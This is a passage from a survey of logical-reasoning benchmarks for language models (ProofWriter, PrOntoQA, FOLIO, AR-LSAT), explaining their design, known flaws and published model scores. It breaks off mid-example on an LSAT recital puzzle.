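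The program is also meant to discard theories that are consistent but have no single right answer. RuleTaker treats "not" as negation as failure, so "Bob is not red" holds whenever the program cannot prove that Bob is red. Suppose a theory contains the rules "If Bob is not red then Bob is blue" and "If Bob is not blue then Bob is red". Each rule's condition negates the other's conclusion, so Bob could be red and not blue, or blue and not red, and the rules give no reason to prefer either answer. Logicians call a theory stratified if it has no such loops through "not".

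Tafjord and colleagues report in their appendix that a bug let a few unstratified theories into RuleTaker. Some theories also broke the rules of Datalog, the formal language behind the dataset, for example by including negative facts. The team therefore generated new theories for ProofWriter. In the closed-world version, all facts and conclusions are positive, so no theory can contradict itself. The open-world version keeps negative facts and conclusions, which makes contradictions possible in principle. The appendix mentions a stratification check for this version but no separate consistency check. However, it describes the data as similar to the original, which had both checks, and none of the three labels would suit a statement that a theory both proves and disproves. The "no" for contradictory information is therefore right for the design of both datasets.

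### The same question under two assumptions

These three sentences come from an example in the ProofWriter paper:

- Erin is young.
- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.

If they are the whole theory, the right answers depend on the convention:

| Statement | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| Erin is young | True | True |
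| Erin is kind | False | Unknown |
| Erin is big | True | Unknown |

Nothing proves that Erin is kind. Under the closed-world assumption, this means she is not kind, so the second rule applies and she is big. Under the open-world assumption, she might be kind, so the rule does not apply and whether she is big is also unknown. Switching from the open-world to the closed-world assumption can therefore change an answer from "unknown" to "true" as well as to "false".

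New information also affects the two versions differently. Adding "Erin is blue" makes her kind under both assumptions. In the closed world, "Erin is big" then changes from true to false because it can no longer be derived. In the open world, it stays unknown. A new premise in the open world can make an unknown statement true or false, but it cannot change a known answer unless it contradicts the theory.

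Closed-world answers can look strange to people. Clark and colleagues give the example of a theory whose only rule is "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". Their model concludes that the car isn't working, because nothing in the theory shows that the car has gas.

Testers do not always tell the model which convention applies. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) prints its prompts for both versions of ProofWriter. Both specify "classical deductive reasoning", and neither explains how to treat a statement that the premises leave open. The one hint is that only the open-world prompt allows the answer "Uncertain". A model that followed the closed-world prompt literally would have no correct answer for "Erin is kind".

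*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) avoids this by stating the convention in each prompt. It keeps the facts, the rule and the question the same and changes only the convention. The convention can also be local, with some properties treated as completely described and others as open. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can follow a stated reading of "not". The strongest open-source model scored between 59% and 74% across four readings, while two frontier models scored 100% on the main test. A weak score on ProofWriter may therefore partly reflect trouble with the convention, at least for smaller models.

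### Finding the missing fact

ProofWriter's abduction task gives the model a theory C and a statement Q that C does not prove. The model must list every missing fact f, other than Q itself, for which C and f together entail Q. If no single fact is enough, the correct answer is "None", as it is for about 30% of the test questions.

Tafjord and colleagues use the open-world version for this task and find the answers by exhaustive search. Their program lists every fact that the theory's vocabulary can express, adds each one in turn and runs a theorem prover to see whether Q now follows. This is practical because the theories are small.

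One of their examples has four facts: Anne is white, Charlie is young, Dave is round and Erin is quiet. The relevant rules are that all white people are smart, young people are smart, and all smart people are rough. The statement to prove is "Dave is rough". Four people and seven attributes give 28 possible positive facts. Four are already in the theory and one is the statement itself, which leaves 23 to try as the missing fact. Facts about the other three people cannot help, because each rule concerns one person at a time. "Dave is smart" completes a proof with one step, and "Dave is young" completes one with two.

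The paper gives these two facts as the full answer, but "Dave is white" also works, because under the example's rules white people are smart and smart people are rough. By the paper's definition, it belongs on the list. Under exact scoring, a model that found all three facts would be marked wrong. One faulty example doesn't show how common such omissions are in the dataset, but a complete search should not produce any.

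Tafjord and colleagues trained a model on abduction questions from D3 theories. It gave exactly the stored list for 94.5% of new D3 questions and 93.5% of D5 questions. Facts that completed longer proofs were harder to find. On the D5 questions, the model found 98.7% of the facts that completed a one-step proof and 78.1% of those that completed a five-step proof, though there were only 96 of these. On handwritten theories about birds and electrical circuits, it gave the stored list for 83.5% of questions.

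Kazemi and colleagues mark ProofWriter "no" for incomplete information because they count only withheld premises, but the dataset tests incompleteness in two other ways. The open-world questions test whether a model notices that the premises don't settle a question, and the abduction task tests whether it can identify what would settle it. The abduction task is more demanding, since a model can answer "unknown" without knowing what is missing.

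Neither task depends on general knowledge. The rule that young people are smart is true only inside the theory, and the answer "Dave is young" means only that his being young would be enough to prove that he is smart, not that he probably is young. In Leap-of-Thought, by contrast, the missing fact is true in the real world. Tafjord and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that a model first names the unstated fact behind an answer and then writes out the whole proof.

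### Answers and proofs at greater depth

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, separately on each of the five sets and tested each version on questions of every depth up to five. The version trained on D3 answered 97.6% of the depth-five questions correctly, even though its training questions went no deeper than three. The version trained on D2 answered only 37.2% of them correctly.

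The model trained on D0 scored 11.2% at depth five, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Every statement in its training questions was either in the theory or could not be proved from it, so the model had learned to treat anything unstated as false. This gives the right answer to every question in D0 but the wrong answer to most of the deeper ones.

RuleTaker's questions don't require models to show their reasoning. ProofWriter stores proofs, more than 3,000 for some questions, so the reasoning can be scored too. The next table gives the results, in percent, of PRover, PRobr and Tafjord and colleagues' own system at every depth. *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced PRobr, which is designed to predict answers and proofs jointly. All three systems were trained on the original D5 questions.

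| Depth | PRover, answers | PRover, proofs | PRobr, answers | PRobr, proofs | ProofWriter, answers | ProofWriter, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 94.3 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 84.8 | 99.9 | 86.1 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 80.5 | 100 | 82.0 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 72.4 | 100 | 76.1 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 100 | 72.2 | 99.3 | 86.4 |

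Answer accuracy barely changes with depth, while proof accuracy declines steadily for all three systems. PRobr answered every depth-five question correctly but got more than a quarter of the proofs wrong.

The ProofWriter figures in the table are for a model that writes the whole proof at once. Tafjord and colleagues also trained a version that derives one new conclusion, adds it to the theory and repeats. When both versions had trained only on questions of depth three or less, the whole-proof version gave 72.9% correct answers and 27.4% correct proofs on closed-world questions of depth five, compared with 98.9% and 87.8% for the step-by-step version. The step-by-step version applies only one rule at a time, so a longer proof only requires it to repeat the same process more times. Its drawback is that it derives every conclusion it can before looking for the answer.

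### Do trained models learn logic or statistical shortcuts?

Clark and colleagues claimed only that their model reproduced a theorem prover's answers, and left open whether it was reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that models trained this way learn statistical patterns instead of learning to reason.

They tested this on SimpleLogic, a simplified relative of RuleTaker with one person, up to 30 attributes, no negation and a maximum depth of six. They first proved that BERT, the 2018 language model also used on CLUTRR, can solve every such problem. They did this by setting its weights by hand so that each layer applies the rules once. If BERT fails after training, it is therefore not because the model is too small.

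Zhang and colleagues generated training problems in two ways. The "rule-priority" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which attributes they prove. The "label-priority" method chooses at random which attributes will be true and then picks facts and rules to match. Both can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but each produces some kinds more often than others. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

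| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

All four rows use the same logic, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well in each. When trained on a mixture of both kinds of problem, BERT did well on the mixture but scored only 55.2% at depth six on a slightly modified version of the label-priority problems.

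One shortcut is the number of rules. A theory with more rules is likely to prove more statements, so "true" becomes a better guess. In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data to remove most of this clue, accuracy on label-priority problems of depth six rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Many other clues remain, including the number of facts and the average length of a rule. Removing them all is impractical, because balancing just one combination of three such features would require generating at least 55 times as much data.

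RuleTaker is better protected against this shortcut than SimpleLogic because each theory comes with equal numbers of true and false questions, so the number of rules does not predict the answer. A useful clue would also have to involve the question, such as whether any rule has a conclusion about the attribute being asked about. Clark and colleagues found a roughly similar weakness. On the most complex of their hand-written circuit theories, the model trained on D5 scored 76.7%, while the one trained on D1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the errors made by the models trained on deeper questions involved rule conclusions that the theory did not prove, mostly of a form that was very rare in the training data.

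They also ran an experiment that counts against a purely statistical explanation. For statements that a theory proved, they deleted one sentence of the theory at a time. When the deleted sentence was essential to the proof, the model correctly changed its answer from true to false 81% of the time. When it was irrelevant, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time. Deleting one sentence out of about 19 hardly alters the overall statistics of a theory, so the model must have been sensitive to which sentences mattered. But a theorem prover would have changed its answer every time an essential sentence was deleted.

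Later work suggests that whether a model learns a general method depends on the model and its training data. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) also found that models tend to overfit to patterns created by the generator's settings. However, one RoBERTa model trained on chains of two to six steps did just as well on chains of up to ten. Other models failed to learn the same patterns. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained small models on an artificial chain-following task, rewarding them for correct final answers. With suitable training data, they solved every test problem, including ones more complex than any they had trained on. These results show that such training can produce a general method, but not that it did so in RuleTaker.

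Another response is to make the answers harder to guess. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) builds RuleTaker-style theories from random 3SAT problems, a standard source of hard logic puzzles, instead of from random facts and rules.

### How current models score

Zhang and colleagues' objection applies most directly to models trained on thousands of problems from one generator. A general-purpose model that is only prompted has had less opportunity to learn a generator's patterns, but its training data may include the published problems. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk for both RuleTaker and ProofWriter in *QMFOL*, and also criticise the repetitive template English of both benchmarks.

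Wording affects how well specially trained models score. Clark and colleagues had crowd-workers rephrase the facts and rules, so that "Bob is cold" might become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". The model trained on D5 scored only 66.6% on these versions. A model that was also trained on rephrased examples scored 98.8%.

Scores on ProofWriter vary widely. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) lists GPT-4, from 2023, at 59.7% and a small model trained on ProofWriter data at 98.6%. Models that reason at length before answering can do well without such training. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reached 94% by reasoning in text. OpenAI's o3-mini also reached 94% when it translated the problem into formal logic for a solver, which cut its errors from 55 to 29. The same approach reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 49%, so a solver helps only if the model translates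 reliably. *SymbolLKG* (2026) reports that its own solver-based system scored 73.6% and often failed to classify the dataset's general rules properly.

Reasoning models had already reached 94% in 2025, so five steps leave little room to tell strong models apart. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) therefore extends the depth to 22. Its problems are written in the programming language Prolog instead of English, and the model must decide whether a statement is provable. The problems contain no distractors, but each condition of a rule can lead to further rules, so the deepest problems are about 62,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read). An ordinary Prolog program solves even the largest problems in half a second.

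All eight models tested did almost perfectly on shallow problems, but most scored close to chance beyond depth ten. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Several models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems grew, much as models overuse "unknown" on BoardgameQA. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements at depth 22.

Even the correct answers were often poorly supported. The program makes a statement unprovable by altering one fact needed to prove it. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 such statements at depth 22, but the available summaries of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, they named a provable fact as the missing one. Asking for the missing fact, as ProofWriter's abduction task does, would have exposed these errors.

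Part of the decline is due to length, because deeper problems are also much longer. Al-Negheimish and colleagues separated the effect of depth from that of length by asking four models questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth zero to 68.3% at depth ten. The same models had scored 99.1% on the original depth-zero problems, which were much shorter, so the extra text alone lowered their accuracy by almost 14 points. The researchers also capped the length of the models' output, and a higher cap might have raised the scores on the deepest problems.

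## PrOntoQA and PrOntoQA-OOD: invented concepts and several kinds of proof

A model can answer a ProofWriter question correctly and still get the proof wrong, as the declining proof scores of PRover and PRobr showed. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA so that a program could check every sentence of a language model's written reasoning. The name stands for "Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering", where an ontology is a set of concepts and the relations between them. A 2023 extension, PrOntoQA-OOD, covers more kinds of proof and is the version in Kazemi and colleagues' comparison.

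### From a chain of concepts to a question

PrOntoQA's generator first makes a chain of three to ten concepts, each a subtype of the next, and gives some of them a property. In one example, the chain runs from cats to carnivores, mammals, vertebrates and animals, and carnivores are given the property "not herbivorous". The generator then assigns a named individual to a random concept in the chain ("Fae is a cat") and follows the chain for a chosen number of steps. From "Fae is a cat", the first step gives "Fae is a carnivore" and the second gives "Fae is not herbivorous". Each step, or hop, applies one rule, so the number of hops is the same as depth in the example of Pavel and the museum.

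A small grammar turns the chain and the proof into English, with slight variations such as "Every cat is a carnivore" and "Cats are carnivores". The question states either the conclusion of the proof or its opposite, with equal probability, and the model has to answer "true" or "false".

If only one sentence in the theory mentions being herbivorous, a model can answer the question about Fae by checking whether that sentence contains the word "not". Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, got almost every label right on such problems. They therefore add a distractor, such as "Every snail is herbivorous", that gives the opposite property to an unconnected concept. The premises remain consistent because nothing in the theory is both a snail and a carnivore.

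### Turning written reasoning back into logic

Each prompt contains eight solved problems with their reasoning written out, followed by a new problem. The grammar is so small that a program can also use it in reverse, to translate each sentence of the model's reply into a logical formula. For example, "Every cat is a carnivore" becomes ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)). The program then checks whether the formula follows from the premises and the model's earlier conclusions. A sentence that the program cannot translate counts as wrong.

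The check also covers whether a step is useful. Suppose the theory contains the sentences about Fae, cats and carnivores, and the goal is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous. The program would judge these steps as follows:

| Step | Judgement |
|---|---|
| From "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" | Valid and useful |
| From "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is not herbivorous" | Valid, but skips a step |
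| From the two rules about cats and carnivores to "Cats are mammals" | Valid, but uses a rule of logic that the stored proofs do not |
| From "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" | Valid but misleading, because it leads away from the goal |
| "Every carnivore is a cat" | Invalid |

A proof counts as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if the proof also contains wrong turns or invalid steps that the path does not depend on. Saparov and He used several versions of this measure. The strictest accepts only steps like the one in the first row, and the most lenient accepts any valid step.

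### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT on problems with one, three and five hops. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance. On five-hop problems about invented concepts, about 93% of that model's steps were valid by the strict standard and about 6% were invalid. But when the theory listed its sentences in the reverse order of the proof, the model gave a valid proof for only 54.5% of these problems. Saparov and He describe this as chance level, but that comparison is fair only for labels, since a model that guesses will rarely write a valid proof.

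In one of the failures, the question is whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The chain leads from zumpuses through tumpuses, wumpuses and impuses to dumpuses, which are not hot. InstructGPT correctly deduced that Alex is a dumpus. It could then have finished the proof with the rule that dumpuses are not hot, but it continued to vumpuses and numpuses, where the chain ended. It then invented a rule that numpuses are jompuses, got back to zumpuses, which are feisty, and answered "true".

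The invented rule is the only invalid step, though the first mistake was an earlier step that was valid but misleading. This was also the most common kind of first mistake in the largest model's incorrect proofs. For smaller models, the first mistake was more likely to be an invalid or skipped step. The further a model strayed from the correct proof, the less likely it was to return to it.

Two attempts to fix this made no significant difference. Sampling 40 replies per problem and choosing the proof with the highest combined score gave 56% valid proofs. Including examples of a search that backs out of dead ends gave 55%.

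*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) gives an algorithm for measuring how hard it is to choose a step. It computes "lookahead", the number of steps a solver must search ahead before it can tell which next step is right. PrOntoQA is easy by this measure because two steps of lookahead are always enough. At each concept, the solver can only choose between a property, which leads nowhere further, and the next concept in the chain. Alex's problem needed only one step of lookahead at the point where InstructGPT went wrong.

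Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) report in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* that even frontier reasoning models fail abruptly at modest lookaheads. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to name the next step of a proof without writing out its reasoning first. When they increased the lookahead gradually during training, the model reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. When they used the full range of lookaheads from the start, with the same amount of computation, it reached about 45%. So a model can learn to plan much further ahead than PrOntoQA requires, at least when it trains on exactly this task.

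### True, false and invented concepts

Most PrOntoQA problems use invented words such as "wumpus", so a model cannot answer from memory. Saparov and He also made two versions with real concepts. The "true" version uses hierarchies that match the real world. The "false" version arranges real concepts at random and may state, for example, that all mammals are cats. Like "No cellist is a musician" in the museum example, these premises conflict with world knowledge but not with one another.

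InstructGPT did much better on the true version than on the other two, and its accuracy there did not fall between three and five hops. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, which let the model skip steps. It did only slightly worse on the false version than on invented concepts, so agreement with world knowledge affected its accuracy more than conflict did.

The size of that help is uncertain because the true version uses only three hand-written hierarchies, and each prompt contains eight solved problems drawn from them. If the three are equally likely, there is a 96% chance that at least one example uses the same hierarchy as the test problem. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the prompt rather than from general knowledge.

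### Six rules instead of one

All the proofs in PrOntoQA use modus ponens, the rule by which "Fae is a carnivore" follows from "Fae is a cat" and "Every cat is a carnivore". Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) extended the generator to six rules in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples*. The following examples imitate the sentence patterns that Hsiao and Dutta (2025) describe in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*.

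| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Max is a lorpus. Every lorpus is loud. | Max is loud. |
| "And" introduction | Max is a lorpus. Max is loud. | Max is a loud lorpus. |
| "And" elimination | Max is a loud lorpus. | Max is a lorpus. |
| "Or" introduction | Max is a lorpus. | Max is loud or a lorpus. |
| Proof by cases | Max is a lorpus or a rompus. Every lorpus is a gorpus. Every rompus is a gorpus. | Max is a gorpus. |
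| Proof by contradiction | Everything that is a lorpus or a rompus is a gorpus. Max is not a gorpus. | Max is not a lorpus and Max is not a rompus. |

The generator also controls the proof's depth, which is again the number of steps in a row, and its width, which is the number of premises that a step combines. For example, a proof by cases with four options is wider than one with two. According to *QMFOL*, by Zheng and colleagues, both range from two to five. A compositional proof combines different rules, for example by using "and" elimination to obtain a premise for a proof by cases.

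"OOD" stands for "out of demonstration", meaning that the solved examples in the prompt can differ in form from the test problem. Their proofs may be shallower or narrower, or each may show a single rule when the test problem combines several. This is harder than PrOntoQA, where the examples and the test problem have the same form, because a model that only imitates the examples will produce a proof with the wrong structure.

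Saparov, Pang and colleagues tested four language models this way. The models could combine rules they had seen only separately, but they had trouble with proofs longer than those in the examples. They also needed worked examples of proof by cases and proof by contradiction before they could produce such proofs. Unlike the other four rules, these two require the model to assume something the premises do not state.

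### A proof by contradiction

The last row of the table has two premises: everything that is a lorpus or a rompus is a gorpus, and Max is not a gorpus. The first half of the conclusion, that Max is not a lorpus, has this proof:

1. Assume that Max is a lorpus.
2. Then Max is a lorpus or a rompus.
3. By the first premise, Max is a gorpus.
4. This contradicts the second premise.
5. The assumption is therefore false, and Max is not a lorpus.

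The same five steps, starting from the assumption that Max is a rompus, prove the other half.

A contradiction appears in step 4, but the input does not contain one. Both premises are true if, for example, Max is none of the three things. They conflict only with the assumption in step 1, which is not a premise. The proof drops this assumption in step 5, along with everything that depended on it. If the premises were inconsistent, a solver could derive a contradiction from them alone. Kazemi and colleagues are therefore correct to mark PrOntoQA-OOD "no" for contradictory information.

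Their other two marks are also correct. Incomplete information gets a "no" because the theory contains every premise the proof needs, and automatic difficulty control gets a "yes" because the rules, depth and width can be set.

Hsiao and Dutta tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 100 problems for each rule. All the models scored above 95% on the rules for introducing "and", eliminating "and", and introducing "or". On proof by cases, the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 scored 0% and the 1.1-billion-parameter OpenELM scored 53%. On proof by contradiction, the largest GPT-2 scored 0% and the slightly larger Stable LM 2 scored 22%.

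The high scores on the easier rules may be weak evidence of reasoning. Each problem ends with "Prove:" and the statement to prove, and for these rules the stored proof is just the premises followed by that statement. A model can therefore get full marks by copying sentences from the prompt in the right order. Proof by cases and proof by contradiction also require sentences that are not in the prompt, such as the assumption in step 1.

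Hsiao and Dutta conclude that reasoning improves sharply above about 1.6 billion parameters, but their results do not fit a simple threshold. A 270-million-parameter version of OpenELM scored 41% on proof by cases, far above the larger GPT-2. The prompts for the GPT-2 models also contained only three solved examples, compared with eight for the other models, because longer prompts did not fit.

Further training on PrOntoQA-OOD problems raised six of the smallest models above 90% on the four easier rules, even without examples in the prompt. The effects on the two harder rules were erratic. One model rose from 3% to 42% on proof by contradiction, while another fell from 30% to 4% on proof by cases.

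The strongest models have since become much better at formal proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that a few of them scored close to the maximum, with some help from added tools. It still concludes that models tend to understand what a rule is for but not exactly how it works.

### What the label leaves out

PrOntoQA has no "unknown" label because the premises settle every question, so the prompt in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* offers only "true" and "false". With only these options, an answer can't show that a model wrongly treated the premises as insufficient, and a guess has a 50% chance of being correct. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) counted replies such as "cannot be determined" as "false", which is the correct answer about half the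 time.

In PrOntoQA-OOD, the statement after "Prove:" always follows from the premises. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng and colleagues took 384 of its four-hop problems and asked ten models whether each conclusion was true or false. The correct answer was always "true", so a model could have scored 100% by giving that answer without reading the problems. The useful information is in the models' reasoning, which they checked with a theorem prover.

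The models had similar accuracy, but their reasoning differed greatly. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained a complete proof and no wrong steps. Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right label without a valid proof. In one reply, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output stated that Sally was a gorpus, which the premises did not support, and built the rest of its proof on that claim.

These results complicate Saparov and He's earlier conclusion that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning. They based it on finding that label accuracy correlated with the most lenient measure of proof accuracy across their 48 experiments. But a correlation between averages does not show that any particular right answer has a valid proof, and it may not hold for other models or for problems with only one possible answer.

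PrOntoQA-OOD's simple sentences make this kind of check unusually reliable. When Zheng and colleagues translated the problems into formal logic, the prover's result matched the stored label in 99.9% of the cases it could process, far more often than on FOLIO. The drawback is that the language is very repetitive. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted only 108 different words in a test set of 1,450 problems.

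Asking another language model to check the proofs worked less well than using Zheng and colleagues' prover-based program. They started with 200 correct proofs and altered three quarters of them by inserting wrong steps, removing necessary ones or doing both. The program correctly identified the type of fault, or its absence, in 99% of cases, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81% for GPT-4o.

The program can misjudge proofs by contradiction because it tests each sentence against the original premises. "Max is a gorpus" is a correct step under the assumption that Max is a lorpus, but the premises state the opposite. The program will count the step as an error unless the translation turns it into an if–then statement. A full check has to track which assumptions apply at each step.

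McGinness and Baumgartner compared leading models from 2023, 2024 and 2025 on 300 PrOntoQA problems with false concepts, distractors and one to three hops. The table shows the models' results when the prompt contained no solved examples or instructions on how to reason. The last column gives the share of correct answers whose written reasoning contained every necessary fact and rule.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Complete reasoning among right answers (%) |
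|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94.3 | 99 |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7 | 100 |

GPT-4 usually wrote only "true" or "false", with no reasoning to check, so its 1% result does not mean that it reasoned badly. When McGinness and Baumgartner told it to work backwards from the question, it answered 98.7% of the problems correctly. Of those correct answers, 96% included all the necessary facts and rules, but only 45.7% gave the steps in the order it had been told to use.

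By 2025 the best models solved nearly all problems this short. Much smaller models could match them by translating the sentences for a solver called Z3, which did the reasoning. Two of these smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, reached 100% when the prompt included three examples and the model could correct a faulty translation.

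## FOLIO and AR-LSAT: problems written by people

The generators behind RuleTaker and PrOntoQA can produce any number of problems, but their sentences all come from a few templates. People wrote the problems in FOLIO (2022) and AR-LSAT (2021), so the language is much more varied. Kazemi and colleagues mark both datasets "no" in all three columns of their comparison.

### Two ways of writing FOLIO

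In *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) tried to combine natural wording and realistic content with long proofs. Their writers were students and researchers who had studied first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". Each FOLIO story is a set of premises with several conclusions, and the model labels each conclusion true, false or unknown.

For 304 of the stories, the writers opened random Wikipedia pages to find a topic and then wrote the premises and conclusions from scratch. Most of these conclusions need one to five premises.

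The other 183 stories began as syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and one conclusion, such as "All cellists are musicians, and all musicians get in free, so all cellists get in free." Syllogisms come in 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. The researchers chained valid forms, using the conclusion of one as a premise of the next, and added "and", "or" and "if". The resulting templates had letters in place of nouns, and the writers replaced the letters with everyday categories. Most of the conclusions in these stories need five to eight premises.

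One of the template stories is about employees. Those who are good at time management are efficient, those who are efficient perform better than others, and those who perform better have more opportunities for promotion. James does not have more opportunities. It follows that he does not perform better than others, so he is not efficient and therefore not good at time management. One conclusion to be judged is that James exercises every week and is good at time management. This is false whether or not he exercises, and the stored label is "false".

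The writers also translated every premise and conclusion into a logical formula. For example, "Tom is not an Eastern wild turkey" became ¬EasternWildTurkey(tom). An inference engine, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then checked that the formulas were well formed and led to the stored labels. Reviewers rewrote 39.2% of the stories because these stories contained factual errors or biased statements. The project took 980 hours and produced about 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, or roughly 40 minutes per conclusion. By comparison, RuleTaker's generator produced 500,000 questions.

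### True, false and unknown

The main example in the FOLIO paper is a story about wild turkeys. Its premises state that there are six types: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated. They also state that Tom is a wild turkey and that he does not belong to any of the first five types. The story has three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey | True | It is the only type left |
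| Tom is an Eastern wild turkey | False | A premise states the opposite |
| Joey is a wild turkey | Unknown | No premise mentions Joey |

"Unknown" works here as it does in the open-world version of ProofWriter. The label is easy to spot when the premises don't mention Joey at all, but other stories make guessing more tempting. In one, butterflies have thin antennae, moths are not butterflies, and *Cerura vinula* is a moth. GPT-4 labelled the conclusion "Cerura vinula does not have thin antennae" true. The correct label is "unknown", because the premises don't rule out moths with thin antennae.

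### Common knowledge written into the premises

People who write stories tend to leave out what everybody knows. If a story states that Lyon is in France and France is in Europe, readers will conclude that Lyon is in Europe, but a theorem prover also needs the rule that if place A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Han and colleagues had their annotators look for such missing knowledge and add it as extra premises. FOLIO therefore supplies the kind of knowledge that Leap-of-Thought deliberately withholds, so "no" is the right mark for incomplete information in the sense of withheld premises.

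The annotators missed some gaps in the premises. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*. It follows that Harry gains knowledge only if he is a person, which no premise states. The story about James has a similar gap, because its rules cover only employees and no premise states that James is one. GPT-4 answered "unknown" to the question about his exercise and time management, which is correct on a strict reading, although it may have done so for another reason.

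Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked the dataset's validation split, which most researchers use for testing. They found that about 2% of its labels depend on background knowledge that the text leaves out.

### Depth and early scores on FOLIO

Depths in FOLIO range from zero to seven, and conclusions need one to eight premises, so depth is apparently the number of premises minus one. For a simple chain like the one about Pavel and the museum, this number equals the number of hops. The most common depth is four, and 28.7% of conclusions have a depth of five or more.

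The next table shows the original results in percent. The prompts for the two GPT models included eight solved examples, while RoBERTa was trained on FOLIO's training problems.

| Model or group | All problems | Wikipedia stories | Template stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 38.5 | – | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 62.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
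| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| People without training in logic | 61.8 | – | – |
| Computer science students who knew first-order logic | 96.0 | – | – |

GPT-4 was 22 points worse on the template stories, which need longer proofs. Han and colleagues suggest that it may also have seen texts similar to the Wikipedia stories during training. RoBERTa was slightly better on the template stories, probably because some of their patterns recur in the training problems. GPT-4's 53.1% is now only of historical interest, but the gap shows that an overall score can obscure large differences between types of story.

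### AR-LSAT: a recital with ten possible orders

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is the entrance exam for American law schools. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021) collected 2,046 analytical reasoning questions for *AR-LSAT* from exams held between 1991 and 2016. Each question is about a puzzle in which the solver must order people or things, divide them into groups or assign something to them. Each question has five possible answers, one of which is correct.

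In one puzzle, Fernando, Ginny, Hakim, Juanita and Kevin will play in a piano recital, one at a time. The rules are:

1. Ginny plays earlier than Fernando.
2. Kevin plays earlier than Hakim and earlier than Juanita.
3. Hakim plays immediately before or immediately after Fernando.

Rule 3 makes Hakim and Fernando a pair. Ginny has to play before Fernando and can't come between the two, so she plays before both of them. Kevin does too, for the same reason. That leaves five arrangements:

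- Kevin, Ginny, Juanita, the pair
- Kevin, Juanita, Ginny, the pair
- Ginny, Kevin, Juanita, the pair
- Kevin, Ginny, the pair, Juanita
- Ginny, Kevin, the pair, Juanita

Either member of the pair can play first, so the rules allow ten of the 120 possible orders. A statement about the recital may hold in all ten, in some or in none:

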